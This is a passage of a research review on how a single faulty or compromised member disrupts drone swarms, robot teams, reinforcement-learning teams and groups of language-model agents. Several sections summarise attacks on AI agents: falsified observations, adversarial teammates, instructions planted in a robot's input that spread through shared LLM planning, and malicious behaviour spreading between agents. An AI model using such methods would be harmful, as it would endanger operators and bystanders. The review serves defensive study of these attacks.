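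The search found 42 distinct failures with 15 underlying causes, and the programs' developers confirmed all 42. In 15 failures drones hit each other, and in 13 they hit something else. In 11 the mission took more than twice its normal time, and in three it stopped altogether. According to the paper's main results, between 35 and 90 per cent of test flights failed, depending on the program, but a chart in the appendix gives different totals. The percentages are also less informative than the number of distinct failures, because the search concentrates on situations likely to cause trouble.

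Some of the flaws are simple omissions:

| Program | Weakness | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | The leader has no rule for avoiding other members | It forces a follower into a wall | Give the leader the followers' avoidance code |
| Adaptive Swarm | The pull on a distant member has no upper limit | The member flies into a wall to rejoin the group | Limit the pull and give obstacles more weight |
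| Adaptive Swarm | The leader judges progress by the group's average position | It flies on while a member is stuck | Make the leader wait |
| SocraticSwarm | Crashed drones keep their tasks | The others wait forever | Reassign the tasks |
| Carnelli's program | Drones do not check an escape route for obstacles | Two drones leave a corner and collide | Check the route first |

The unlimited pull in Adaptive Swarm resembles the weakness that Yao and colleagues found in the Vicsek algorithm. In both, the rule that keeps the group together overpowers the rule that avoids obstacles once a drone is, or appears to be, too far away. The two research groups found this in different programs with different kinds of disturbance, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one program.

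A flaw in SocraticSwarm means that losing one drone can stop a whole mission, even if no other drone crashes. The program assigns tasks by bidding and does not exclude crashed drones, so the swarm waits indefinitely for tasks that will never be completed. This flaw caused 119 test flights to fail.

### Failures reproduced with real drones

Jung and colleagues reproduced three of the Adaptive Swarm failures in a laboratory with four real drones and a hostile one. In the first, the hostile drone approached the group at the same time as a moving obstacle. The leader's software added up the forces from both, which steered the leader into the obstacle. All four drones fell to the ground, but strings connected them to a shared load, so their fall is not evidence that the failure spread through their coordination.

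The second test shows one-step propagation more clearly. The hostile drone directly disturbed only the leader, which backed away towards a follower near a wall. The leader had no rule for avoiding other members, so it kept going until the follower crashed into the wall.

In the third test, the hostile drone chased one follower, which blocked another's path and left it stuck behind a wall. The leader and the remaining follower continued for a while, but eventually the whole group could make no progress. This comes closer to a cascade than the crashes do because one drone's failure held up the others, although no further drone was lost.

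These flights confirm that the simulated failures can happen to real aircraft. The paper does not report how many attempts the flights took, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* (Jung, 2024) presents the tool alongside two related systems, one that finds and repairs configuration errors in swarms and one that generates harder test missions.

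### One swarm, four failure rates

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, also used hostile drones but guided the search differently. Their tool continually scores how close the swarm is to breaking five limits: distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing between members and progress towards the goal. It targets a member with many close neighbours, simulates several positions for the hostile drone and chooses the one that brings the swarm closest to breaking a limit. A real attacker could not preview the swarm's reaction in this way.

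They tested Adaptive Swarm, Carnelli's program and a navigation program by C. Howard. For comparison, they also ran Jung and colleagues' method, part of which they had to rebuild from the published description. Each result below comes from 2,000 missions, except those for undisturbed flights, which come from 50 flights per program. They tried random search only on Adaptive Swarm.

| Missions that failed | Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | Carnelli's program, 15 drones | Howard's program, 6 drones |
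|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Random search | 14% | – | – |
| Method of Jung and colleagues | 76% | 85% | 29% |
| RSFuzz, one hostile drone | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| RSFuzz, several hostile drones | 97% | Over 99% | 66% |

The first column has four very different failure rates for the same disturbed swarm, mostly because the searches differed in quality. The highest rates also depend on the unrealistic assumption that a hostile drone can appear instantly at a new position. This happens in the version with several hostile drones, where only one is active at a time.

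Studies also differ in what they call "random search". Zhou and colleagues placed the hostile drone at a random position around a randomly chosen swarm member. The random search that Jung and colleagues used for comparison still concentrated on tests similar to those that had already failed. In Adaptive Swarm, it produced 1,282 failed flights in 24 hours, compared with 1,554 for the guided search. Across all four programs, it found 23 of the 42 distinct failures. An untargeted disturbance may therefore expose many of the cruder flaws, while the guided search is most useful for failures that depend on precise timing.

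Crowding affected how drones crashed. In Adaptive Swarm with four drones, 10 per cent of the failures that RSFuzz found with one hostile drone were collisions between members, and the rest were collisions with obstacles. With eight drones, 68 per cent were collisions between members. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the hostile drone may set off chain collisions in the larger groups. However, each test mission ended at the first crash, so the tests cannot show whether that crash would have led to others.

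The results for the other two programs are less informative about coordination. Carnelli's program has no rule to stop its drones from hitting each other, and Zhou and colleagues left such collisions out of its results. Jung and colleagues had excluded Howard's program, among others, because they judged that its drones did not really cooperate.

A search also finds mostly the kinds of failure its score rewards. RSFuzz found more kinds of crash in Adaptive Swarm than Jung and colleagues' method did, but it missed all three flaws that delay or stop the mission. Zhou and colleagues explain that the drones crashed among the dense obstacles before they could run out of time.

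### Hostile drones inside a ring of guards

Hostile drones can also pose as members of a swarm. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated a swarm that guards a target by circling it. Each member keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour at an angle, which makes the ring rotate. The members exchange no messages and cannot tell whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm.

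The hostile drones keep their distance from each other but ignore the guards, which give way to them and bunch up elsewhere. In this, they resemble the stubborn agents in the averaging models. The attack is meant to open a gap in the ring, and Wolf and colleagues measured the largest gap as a share of the circle. They ran 9,072 simulations with 8 to 64 guards and two to eight hostile drones.

With eight guards and two hostile drones, the average gap was 23.5 per cent of the circle. With 64 guards, it was 6.5 per cent for two hostile drones and 7.8 per cent for eight. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the attack works better against small swarms. Part of the difference may reflect normal spacing, because evenly spaced guards would be 12.5 per cent of the circle apart in a group of eight and 1.6 per cent apart in a group of 64.

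The attack never opened a gap when the guards could move twice as far in each round to get away from a neighbour as to correct their distance from the target. The published averages appear to count the runs with this setting, a quarter of the total, as zero. If so, the average gap in the other runs with eight guards and two hostile drones was about 31 per cent.

The study measured gaps, not crashes, and always used at least two hostile drones. It shows that a few hostile drones can rearrange a swarm even when the other drones follow their rules perfectly, but not what a single hostile drone can do or whether any drone would fail.

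### Repairs and their side effects

The setting that protected the ring gave more weight to keeping drones apart, and the Vicsek algorithm's crashes came from giving too much weight to keeping them together. However, the tests of repairs show that making drones avoid things more strongly can replace crashes with delays.

Jung and colleagues made Adaptive Swarm more sensitive to obstacles and repeated the 24-hour search. The number of flights that ended in a crash fell from 708 to 126, but the number in which the group left a stuck member behind and then stalled rose from 242 to 453. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they increased by a third the distance at which Adaptive Swarm's drones start to avoid an obstacle. The search caused fewer failures, but some missions ran out of time because the drones turned away too early.

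Repairs can also interfere with each other. Each repair that Jung and colleagues made fixed its intended flaw. When they combined all the repairs for Adaptive Swarm, the crashes disappeared, but 104 flights still stalled or took too long. One repair made the leader wait for slower members, while another made the drones avoid obstacles more actively, and together they often left the group stuck. After the researchers halved the increases in two avoidance settings, another 24-hour search found no failures. Across the four programs, the combined repairs added 2 to 11 per cent overhead.

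Yao and colleagues did not test any repairs. They recommend that designers allow for sensor errors when balancing the control rules and protect GPS more strictly on missions where drones pass close to obstacles.

A failure rate depends on the search used to measure it, and so does a finding of no failures after a repair. The 24-hour tests show only that one tool could no longer break the repaired programs with a hostile drone. Those tests did not include false positions. The 2023 version of SwarmFuzz had also found nothing wrong with the Olfati-Saber algorithm.

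## Swarms run by learned controllers and language models

The programs in the simulated attacks followed rules that engineers had written. A drone can also learn its rules through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Researchers call each learning program an agent and the behaviour it learns a policy. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together for a shared reward and then act separately, each on what it can observe. Other swarms use language models, which plan and coordinate in ordinary text. In both cases, the designers may not have specified how one member should react when another misbehaves.

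### How teammates come to rely on each other

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits. Suppose a team of two drones scores 10 points if both advance, 2 if both hold back, and -5 if only one advances. After training, both advance nearly every time. If a fault then makes one always hold back, the other keeps advancing, and the team loses 5 points each time. The healthy drone could earn the team 2 points by also holding back, but it had little chance to learn this because its teammate rarely held back in training.

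Real policies respond to many inputs at once, which makes such gaps harder to find. A healthy drone may have learned to leave the eastern half of a search area to a teammate that always went there. If the teammate circles in the west instead, the healthy drone sees a combination of positions that never occurred in its training, and nobody knows what its policy will do. Policies usually stay fixed after training, so the drone cannot learn from the experience.

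*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar gap in the training software. QMIX, a common method, estimates the team's reward by combining the agents' estimates of how good their own actions are. It assumes every agent will choose its best action, so its estimates become inaccurate when one does not. Lin and colleagues suspected that the cooperation that makes these teams perform well also makes them more vulnerable to the failure of one member.

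### The StarCraft experiment of 2020

The researchers tested this in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a trained team of two "Stalkers" and three "Zealots" fought an identical set of opponents. One Stalker was the victim, and its four teammates kept their trained policies. The researchers used a second learning program to find which of the victim's actions would harm the team most. They first made the victim take these actions directly, then tried to induce them by slightly falsifying its observations.

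Each row below comes from 500 games in which they controlled the victim directly, apart from the normal games in the first row:

| How the victim chose its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| Worst action by its own estimate | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Learned to harm the team | 9.4 | 0% |

False observations lowered the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 points under direct control, and the team won no games. The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9 per cent. However, random actions alone made the team lose nearly every game, so the elaborate attack added little.

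The team may have lost simply because it was a fighter short, rather than because the teammates relied on the victim. When the victim took the action it rated worst, it walked out of the enemy's sight and hid, leaving four agents to fight five. In a standard model of battles, where each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still fighting, five fighters beat four equally skilled ones and have three survivors. The trained team was more skilful than its opponents, so the model is only a rough guide. But Lin and colleagues report no games in which the fifth agent was simply absent, so the win rates can't be used to separate the effect of misleading the teammates from the effect of losing a fighter. The researchers did sometimes see the victim lure teammates away, which is closer to a failure that spreads.

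The fall to zero also depends on the game, because a small disadvantage in a battle can lead to total defeat. Five drones surveying an area could lose one and still cover most of it. But the underlying weakness would still affect drones with policies trained in this way, because a bad teammate would also behave in ways unfamiliar to them.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this test, attacking one Stalker on the same map, and reports that its attack lowers reward more than an earlier one designed for cooperative teams.

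*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) more directly tests teammates' reliance on one another. One attacker learns to act in ways that lead the others to harm the team, without tampering with their observations. The paper reports that the attack worked in StarCraft, in simulated robot control and on real robots.

In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker disturbs one agent, then selects and disturbs the teammates that respond to it. This exploits the agents' reliance on each other, but the attacker disturbs these teammates directly, so their failures are not evidence of a cascade. Some attacks may need to reach much more of the team. One attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) remained strong when it targeted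 at least half of the agents.

### The most damaging members of a large team

The harm an attacker can do to a large team depends on which members it controls, but there are too many combinations to test. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that avoids training an attacker for each combination. The software learns from recordings of normal play to estimate how much reward the team would lose if particular agents acted as harmfully as possible, then chooses the agents to attack one at a time. The estimates correlated with the results of actual attacks at 0.97 in a battle game and 0.91 in a taxi game.

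In the largest battle game, the researchers took over 18 of 144 agents. The team's average reward was 731 when they chose the agents at random, 693 when they chose those with the most others in view, and 505 when they used their search to choose. In a game where they took over 8 of 64 agents, the average rewards were 298, 305 and 282, so the method of choosing made little difference.

An agent's number of neighbours predicted its importance poorly, unlike in the network models, where losing the best-connected members often did the most harm. Agents in the middle of the crowd had many neighbours but did little fighting, and those at the front mattered more. Similarly, the most critical drone in a swarm might be the one closest to an obstacle or the only one covering part of a search area.

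The attacks always used at least four compromised agents, but Li and colleagues also estimated how a single compromised agent affected each teammate. In the battle game, that agent mainly harmed others in its own row. In the taxi game, it mainly harmed those on its left, because it blocked their way to the busy centre. These estimates suggest that the harm from one compromised agent can be quite local, but they do not show whether a harmed teammate goes on to harm others.

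The researchers also tested the Vicsek alignment model, which is closer to a drone swarm than either game. Their search again found groups that did more damage than randomly selected ones. The groups it found made up between a fifth and a half of the flock, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of one compromised drone.

### Training teams to tolerate a bad member

In a larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same research group (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ran 82,620 experiments on quadcopter swarms, robot hands, traffic signals and power-grid voltage. They simulated the quadcopters in an environment designed so that policies can transfer to real aircraft. The disturbances included false observations and altered actions, which affected either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly.

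A team that coped with slightly altered actions by every agent could still fail when a single agent received false observations. If the same is true of a particular drone swarm, a successful flight in gusty wind, which disturbs every drone's movement, would not show that the swarm could tolerate one drone with a false GPS position.

The study also measured recovery by starting the agents in a disturbed state and then letting them act without further interference. This resembles a swarm whose GPS signal has returned to normal after a drone has strayed. Better training settings improved recovery by an average of 60 per cent and performance during disturbances by 35 per cent. Having all agents share one neural network, a common way to save training time, could make a team less robust.

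These averages cover all four systems, so they do not give the improvement for drones alone. The single-agent tests were also milder than a full compromise. When the researchers altered one agent's actions, they mixed a harmful policy into its normal one with a weight of only 20 per cent.

Agents can practise with faulty teammates during training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two opponents to the training process. One selects the agent and the moment for which a fault would do the most harm, and the other controls the faulty agent, either at random or to do as much harm as possible. Performance improved by up to 117 per cent in StarCraft, 45 per cent in a foraging game and 21 per cent in a game of tag. None of these games involves flight.

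Training with failures helped less in a simulated drone task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026), drones collect data from ground sensors while some of them permanently drop out. The remaining drones stayed effective, but teams trained with such losses did not consistently outperform teams trained without them.

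The difference may come from what the surviving drones observe. Lamenza and colleagues trained all their policies with teams of varying size, and a lost drone disappears from its teammates' inputs immediately. Three survivors from a team of four therefore face much the same situation as a team that started with three. A compromised drone that keeps flying stays in its teammates' inputs, and training with smaller teams does not prepare the teammates for its behaviour. Their simulation also assumes reliable communication and lets drones change speed and direction instantly, so it leaves out the delays that make real collisions more likely.

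### One faulty language-model agent in a group

Language-model agents exchange text, so a faulty one usually spreads a wrong statement or bad work instead of a false position. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems of two to five agents. The systems wrote code, solved arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged texts. Two were chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next. Two were groups of equals that exchange messages in both directions, and two were hierarchies with an agent that evaluates the others' work.

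Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, kept the agents sound and damaged or blocked the messages between them. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs on web, office and programming tasks. The two studies appear to disagree about which arrangement is safest:

| Arrangement | Performance lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite faulty messages (*When Messages Go Wrong*) |
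|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Equals | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The two studies disagree largely because they apply their labels to different arrangements. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the evaluating agent compares several answers to the same problem, so it has a good chance of noticing a wrong one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the hierarchy has a supervisor with a single worker. The group of equals, which the paper calls "flat", is a chain with a second route that takes the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. In both studies, the best arrangement gave the deciding agent a second version to use or compare.

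The second route helped almost only when messages failed at the last handover. When they failed earlier, success rates differed by less than 0.7 percentage points between arrangements, because the worker had not yet produced any evidence to send by either route. A second route would also do little against a faulty worker, which would send the same wrong evidence along both. Comparing messages fails to expose a spoofed drone for the same reason.

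*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical model of such groups. In the model, how far an error spreads depends on where it enters, which agent's output counts, and how the agents are linked.

The hierarchy's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues give its losses as 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for their two ways of introducing errors, and the first is larger than the 10.5 per cent for equals. In the main tests of hierarchies, the faulty agent was always a subordinate. When the researchers moved the fault to the agent that hands out the work, in one chain and one group of equals, performance fell further. In the chain, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. A hierarchy may therefore tolerate a faulty subordinate but, like a leader-follower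 formation, be vulnerable to a faulty leader.

In a three-agent chain that wrote code, a faulty coder reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge doubtful work and adding an inspector to correct messages raised the score to 75.0. Obvious errors sometimes improved some groups' results, because another agent asked for a correction and the group fixed older mistakes as well.

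The percentages from these text tasks do not apply to flight. An inspector can find a mistake in code by rereading it, but a drone cannot check a neighbour's position without a separate measurement, such as a distance from its own camera. Drones that update their course ten times a second also have no time for discussion. As in the text tasks, a second source helps if the same fault cannot affect both sources.

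Language-model agents can also struggle with tasks as simple as agreeing on a number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), every agent exchanged proposals with every other, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Larger groups agreed less reliably even when all the agents were honest. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested 15 honest agents with a growing number of Byzantine ones and found that agreement could fail even when consensus theory guaranteed it for that number of Byzantine agents.

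These failures are consistent with the theorems about filtering, which assume that every healthy member calculates its next value by a fixed rule. A language model given the same numbers may output a different value. Designers can keep the agreement step in conventional software, as in *LLM-Flock* (2025), where each robot's language model proposes a formation plan and a separate consensus procedure combines the plans. How much one bad plan can change the group's formation then depends on that procedure, as in any other swarm.

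### Language models that direct drones

In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated a language model that decided which of 20 ground sensors three drones should serve. An attacker falsified the sensors' reports to make the model neglect the sensors that most urgently needed a visit. Without protection, the model issued exactly the schedule the attacker wanted in 6.6 per cent of time slots. Software that detected false reports reduced this to 0.1 per cent.

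However, this protection made the overall result worse. The system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, so the model worked with outdated information. Depending on the detector, the system lost 79 or 74 per cent more data than with no defence. A different safeguard corrected schedules that neglected a sensor, whatever the reason. It detected no attacks but reduced the extra data loss they caused by 37.5 per cent. A drone that rejects a neighbour's suspicious position report faces a similar problem replacing the rejected information, because it still needs to know where that neighbour is.

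The drones in this simulation flew preset paths, so the false reports led to wasted visits but could not cause a crash. The error passed from the ground sensors to one central scheduler, not from drone to drone. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) found in *When Prompts Control Robots* that central planning can also spread an error between robots. In their simulation, false instructions in one household robot's input affected its teammates when a single request to the language model planned for all of them. Separate requests reduced the effect but did not remove it.

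### The argument about cascading security failures

Hammond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such problems could grow as more AI agents interact. They expect connected agents to fail in correlated ways that nobody anticipated. Small faults that are tolerable in one agent could also add up through feedback between agents, and inspecting each agent separately might not reveal the danger. More agents also give attackers more places to start, and some agents may have reasons to manipulate others. They therefore want developers to monitor the interactions between agents and design security rules for whole groups.

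This is an argument about what could happen. It cites other conceptual work, not measurements, for correlated failures. It also groups common-cause failures, such as those from a software flaw shared by all agents, with cascades that build through feedback. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists cascading failures among the risks from interacting agents, but expert opinion does not show how often they occur.

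Experiments with text agents provide more direct evidence for cascades. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a group. When the agents were arranged in a chain, each passed the error to the next, and the share that had adopted it rose step by step. Huang and colleagues also cite *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), which showed that malicious behaviour can spread between agents through their conversations and stored memories.

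Cascading failures could be harder to stop in drones that plan with language models, because a drone could store a false claim, such as a report that a route is clear, and repeat it after the compromised drone has left the group. Operators would then have to remove the claim from the other drones' memories as well as remove the compromised drone.

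## Experiments with physical robots and drones

Physical trials include conditions that simulators simplify or leave out, such as gusts of wind, lost messages and slow motors. The clearest measurements of how a faulty member affects a group come from wheeled robots. The largest drone flights considered here had no compromised members, and they show how a well-tuned swarm copes with ordinary errors in every drone.

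### Why a dead robot can do less harm than a broken one

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, listed the faults that could occur in one robot of a swarm and worked out how each would affect the group. Their robots have to find a beacon and surround it. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the group and turns round. This rule keeps the swarm together without the robots having to report their positions.

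A robot that loses all power stops broadcasting, and the others drive around it as they would any obstacle. If only its motors fail, it stands still but keeps broadcasting. Neighbours that start to leave it behind lose contact and turn back, so the broken robot holds the group back. At worst, the swarm never reaches the beacon, even though every healthy robot follows its rule correctly.

Winfield and Nembrini considered all 30 combinations of six kinds of fault and five group behaviours. They found no effect in 15, a minor effect in nine and a serious effect in six. The serious effect was always anchoring, caused either by failed motors or by a software fault that leaves the robot standing still or turning on the spot. The analysis was qualitative, with no counted trials, and assumed that only a few robots had failed.

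Some of these ratings would change for drones. A drone whose motors fail falls out of the swarm, so the closest equivalent to an anchor is a drone that hovers in place while still reporting its position. Software that attracts drones to distant neighbours would pull the others back towards it. Winfield and Nembrini also rated a failed radio as a minor fault, because the other robots can still detect the affected robot with their own short-range sensors. Drones that avoid each other using only reported positions could not detect a drone that kept flying after its radio failed.

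### Trials with ten robots

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) measured anchoring with ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Each robot flashes an infrared signal. A robot that has not had to avoid another for 2.5 seconds turns towards the flashes around it, which keeps the group together. Robots that can see a beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than those in shadow, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres per minute. No robot can sense the beacon's direction by itself, and the method needs at least five working robots.

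The researchers disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. They ran each case ten times:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline: failed robot does not slow the group | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors that still signals | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors that still signal | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

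The extra 59 seconds for one dead robot could easily be chance, since times varied by well over 100 seconds between runs. The extra 551 seconds for one robot with failed motors is too large to explain this way. The 551-second figure probably understates the harm, because the average leaves out swarms that never escaped.

Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with the failed ones. In the runs with two failures that the swarm survived, as many as three healthy robots did so. A trapped robot also flashes, so it could add to the pull on the others and turn a failure that spreads only one step into a cascade. The trials did not measure how much of the pull came from trapped robots.

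### The estimated effect of swarm size

Bjerknes and Winfield then used a model to estimate how reliable larger swarms would be. In the model, a swarm copes as long as no more than 10 per cent of its robots fail in the time it takes to leave a failed robot behind. That time is 87.9 seconds multiplied by the number of robots, because a larger group has further to travel and this kind of group also moves more slowly as it grows. Each robot fails once in eight hours on average, a figure from an earlier study of 13 other robots. The formula gives these results for three sizes:

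| Robots | Time to leave a failed robot behind | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Probability of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the expected number of failures, because twice as many robots are at risk for twice as long. With more reliable robots, the swarm can grow larger before this becomes a problem. If each robot failed once in 24 hours, a swarm of about 70 would be as reliable as the swarm of 20 in the table.

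The trials did not include a swarm of 40, and the 10 per cent limit comes from groups of ten. The estimate also depends on how slowly the robots move. A drone swarm 50 metres across, flying at 5 metres per second, would pass a hovering member in ten seconds. Even if anchoring tripled that to 30 seconds, 40 drones with the same failure rate would average only 0.04 further failures in that time. The difference between dead and partly working members therefore matters more for drones than the limit on swarm size.

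Anchoring also requires robots to depend on each other. In simulated swarms of 5 to 20 robots gathering resources, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that motor failures in open spaces could cripple the affected robots but had little or no effect on the rest, unless too few working robots remained or others depended on a failed one.

Partial failures are also harder to notice than complete ones. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection methods for robot swarms often wait for a robot to stop answering messages. These methods miss a robot that can still transmit but can't move. Intermittent faults, such as a GPS signal that degrades among buildings, are even harder to catch because they may leave little trace.

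Ground robots can also push a failed robot aside, which drones cannot safely do in flight. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025) describes a technique that lets a crowded group of robots work together to reposition a faulty one.

### False data among real robots

A robot that sends false data can have more influence than one that stands still. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), five honest wheeled robots had to agree on a heading while three malicious ones interfered. Each malicious robot also posed as two others, so the honest robots received values from nine false members. Without protection, all the robots soon adopted the malicious heading, which caused a crash.

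An earlier defence, which gradually learned which members to trust, eventually excluded the false ones, but by then the honest robots had accepted an average of about 70 false messages per trial. The researchers replayed 35 trials from recorded data, and in all of them the final heading lay outside the range of the honest robots' original headings. Averaging does not return a group to its old course, so even a short period of false data can permanently change its heading.

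Kaminsky and colleagues also tested false data from a single robot. Three robots built a shared map by training neural networks on their own camera images and exchanging the results. An attacker replaced about 90 per cent of one robot's messages with data from a false map. This was enough to make the shared map almost identical to the attacker's version, which placed a nonexistent obstacle across a clear path and hid a real hazard. The test did not measure whether robots using the map would crash.

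*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) introduces Raven, a tool that searches for false data that disrupts either of two collision avoidance methods. ORCA calculates the smallest change in velocity that would keep two robots from colliding and has each robot make half of it. GLAS uses a neural network that learned from a planner that had information about the whole group, but in flight the network uses only nearby information.

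ORCA makes drones share responsibility for avoiding each other, so a false position report from one can leave them too close together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drones must pass at least 1 metre apart but are on course to pass at 0.4 metres. Each should move aside by 0.3 metres. If one reports a position 0.6 metres farther from the other's path than it really is, the other calculates that the gap is already wide enough and does not move. Only the misreporting drone moves, so the gap is 0.7 metres unless the drones have time and space to correct it.

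Raven looks for attacks that need few false reports and small changes in position, using a randomised search combined with temporal logic, a formal notation for describing what happens and when. It also looks for attacks that stay within normal sensor noise and remain consistent over time and space. A check for sudden jumps in a drone's reported position would not expose these attacks.

The researchers tested the attacks in a numerical simulator, in a more realistic simulator and on Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadcopters. They report that a single injection of false data could push robots off course or make them collide, and they identify five design flaws in the two methods. The abstract combines the results from all three test environments, so it does not establish that real drones collided. As with fuzzing, the search was for damaging cases, so it does not measure how often they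 would arise by accident. Because the tool found weaknesses in both a geometric rule and a learned one, replacing one type with the other is unlikely to solve the problem.

*Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) describes flights in which three Crazyflie drones followed three ground vehicles near an initially unknown zone that could disable the drones' sensing. When a drone lost sensing temporarily, the team backed away, then approached the vehicles again after that drone recovered. When the loss was permanent, the team kept a safe distance from the zone for the rest of the task.

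One impaired drone thus changed the flight of the whole team, as the designers intended. The controller adjusts to the number of unaffected drones, so it needs data on which ones are faulty. A drone that reports a false position does not signal to the other drones that it is faulty.

### Thirty drones with ordinary errors

Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters without deliberately making any of them faulty, but all the drones had imperfect data. Their satellite position readings were off by 2 to 3 metres, and contact could fail for about a second. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity 11 times per second over two radios, and nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80 per cent of these messages.

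The drones all flew at the same height, at 4, 6 or 8 metres per second, within a virtual square 200 to 260 metres wide. In flights of 10 to 15 minutes, they did not collide with each other or with obstacles, or develop dangerous oscillations. The published measurements come from stable flights that the researchers chose to illustrate typical patterns, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

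Radio communication was most reliable between nearby drones, where it mattered most. Drones within 20 metres of each other received nearly every message, and long gaps mainly affected those more than 50 metres apart. During a gap, each drone calculated its neighbour's position as if the neighbour had kept its last reported velocity. If the neighbour braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would be 2 metres from its calculated position after one second, an error no larger than that of the satellite receiver. The drones were far enough apart to tolerate such errors, because a drone's nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres away on average and no closer than about 5 metres.

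A compromised drone could use up this margin even with a fairly small error. The smaller offset in Yao and colleagues' simulations, 5 metres, is about twice the normal error in these flights. Receivers close together share part of their normal error, and that part cancels out when a drone subtracts one position from another, but a false offset in one drone remains. An attacker can also keep the offset pointing the same way until a neighbour reaches an obstacle. Filling gaps by assuming a constant velocity can increase the error. If a drone's reported velocity is wrong by 5 metres per second, its assumed position will be wrong by another 5 metres after a one-second gap.

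The researchers also used more cautious settings in flight than in simulation. The settings that scored best in simulation still produced occasional collisions, which the researchers defined as any approach within 3 metres. Before flying, they strengthened the repulsion between drones, increased alignment to suppress oscillations and made the virtual walls act from further away. These changes spread the drones out and slowed their response. The successful flights show that a swarm with generous safety margins can tolerate ordinary errors, but they did not test the denser swarm that the computer search ranked highest.

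### How closely flight matches simulation

Flocking rules that are stable in a simple simulator often oscillate on real drones. Each drone reacts to where its neighbours were a moment ago, moves too far and has to correct itself. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reduced this oscillation in a flock of ten drones by using smooth forces, strong damping and some tolerance for spacing errors. But Vásárhelyi and colleagues, from the same group, later described the resulting paths as quite oscillatory and said the system did not work above 4 metres per second.

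*Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) compared simulations with real flights and found the results "quite similar in general". The simulator included delays, noise and limited radio range, but did not explicitly model GPS outages. The agreement therefore supports the simulator's predictions for normal flight, but gives little information about a drone with a persistent false position.

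For the 2018 model, the researchers deliberately overestimated the errors that real drones would face. Their simulator also used a constant delay and a fixed radio range, whereas real messages arrived irregularly and less often over longer distances. Overestimating noise is sensible preparation for a flight, but the simulator could still underestimate the effects of a compromised drone, because every simulated drone follows the rules.

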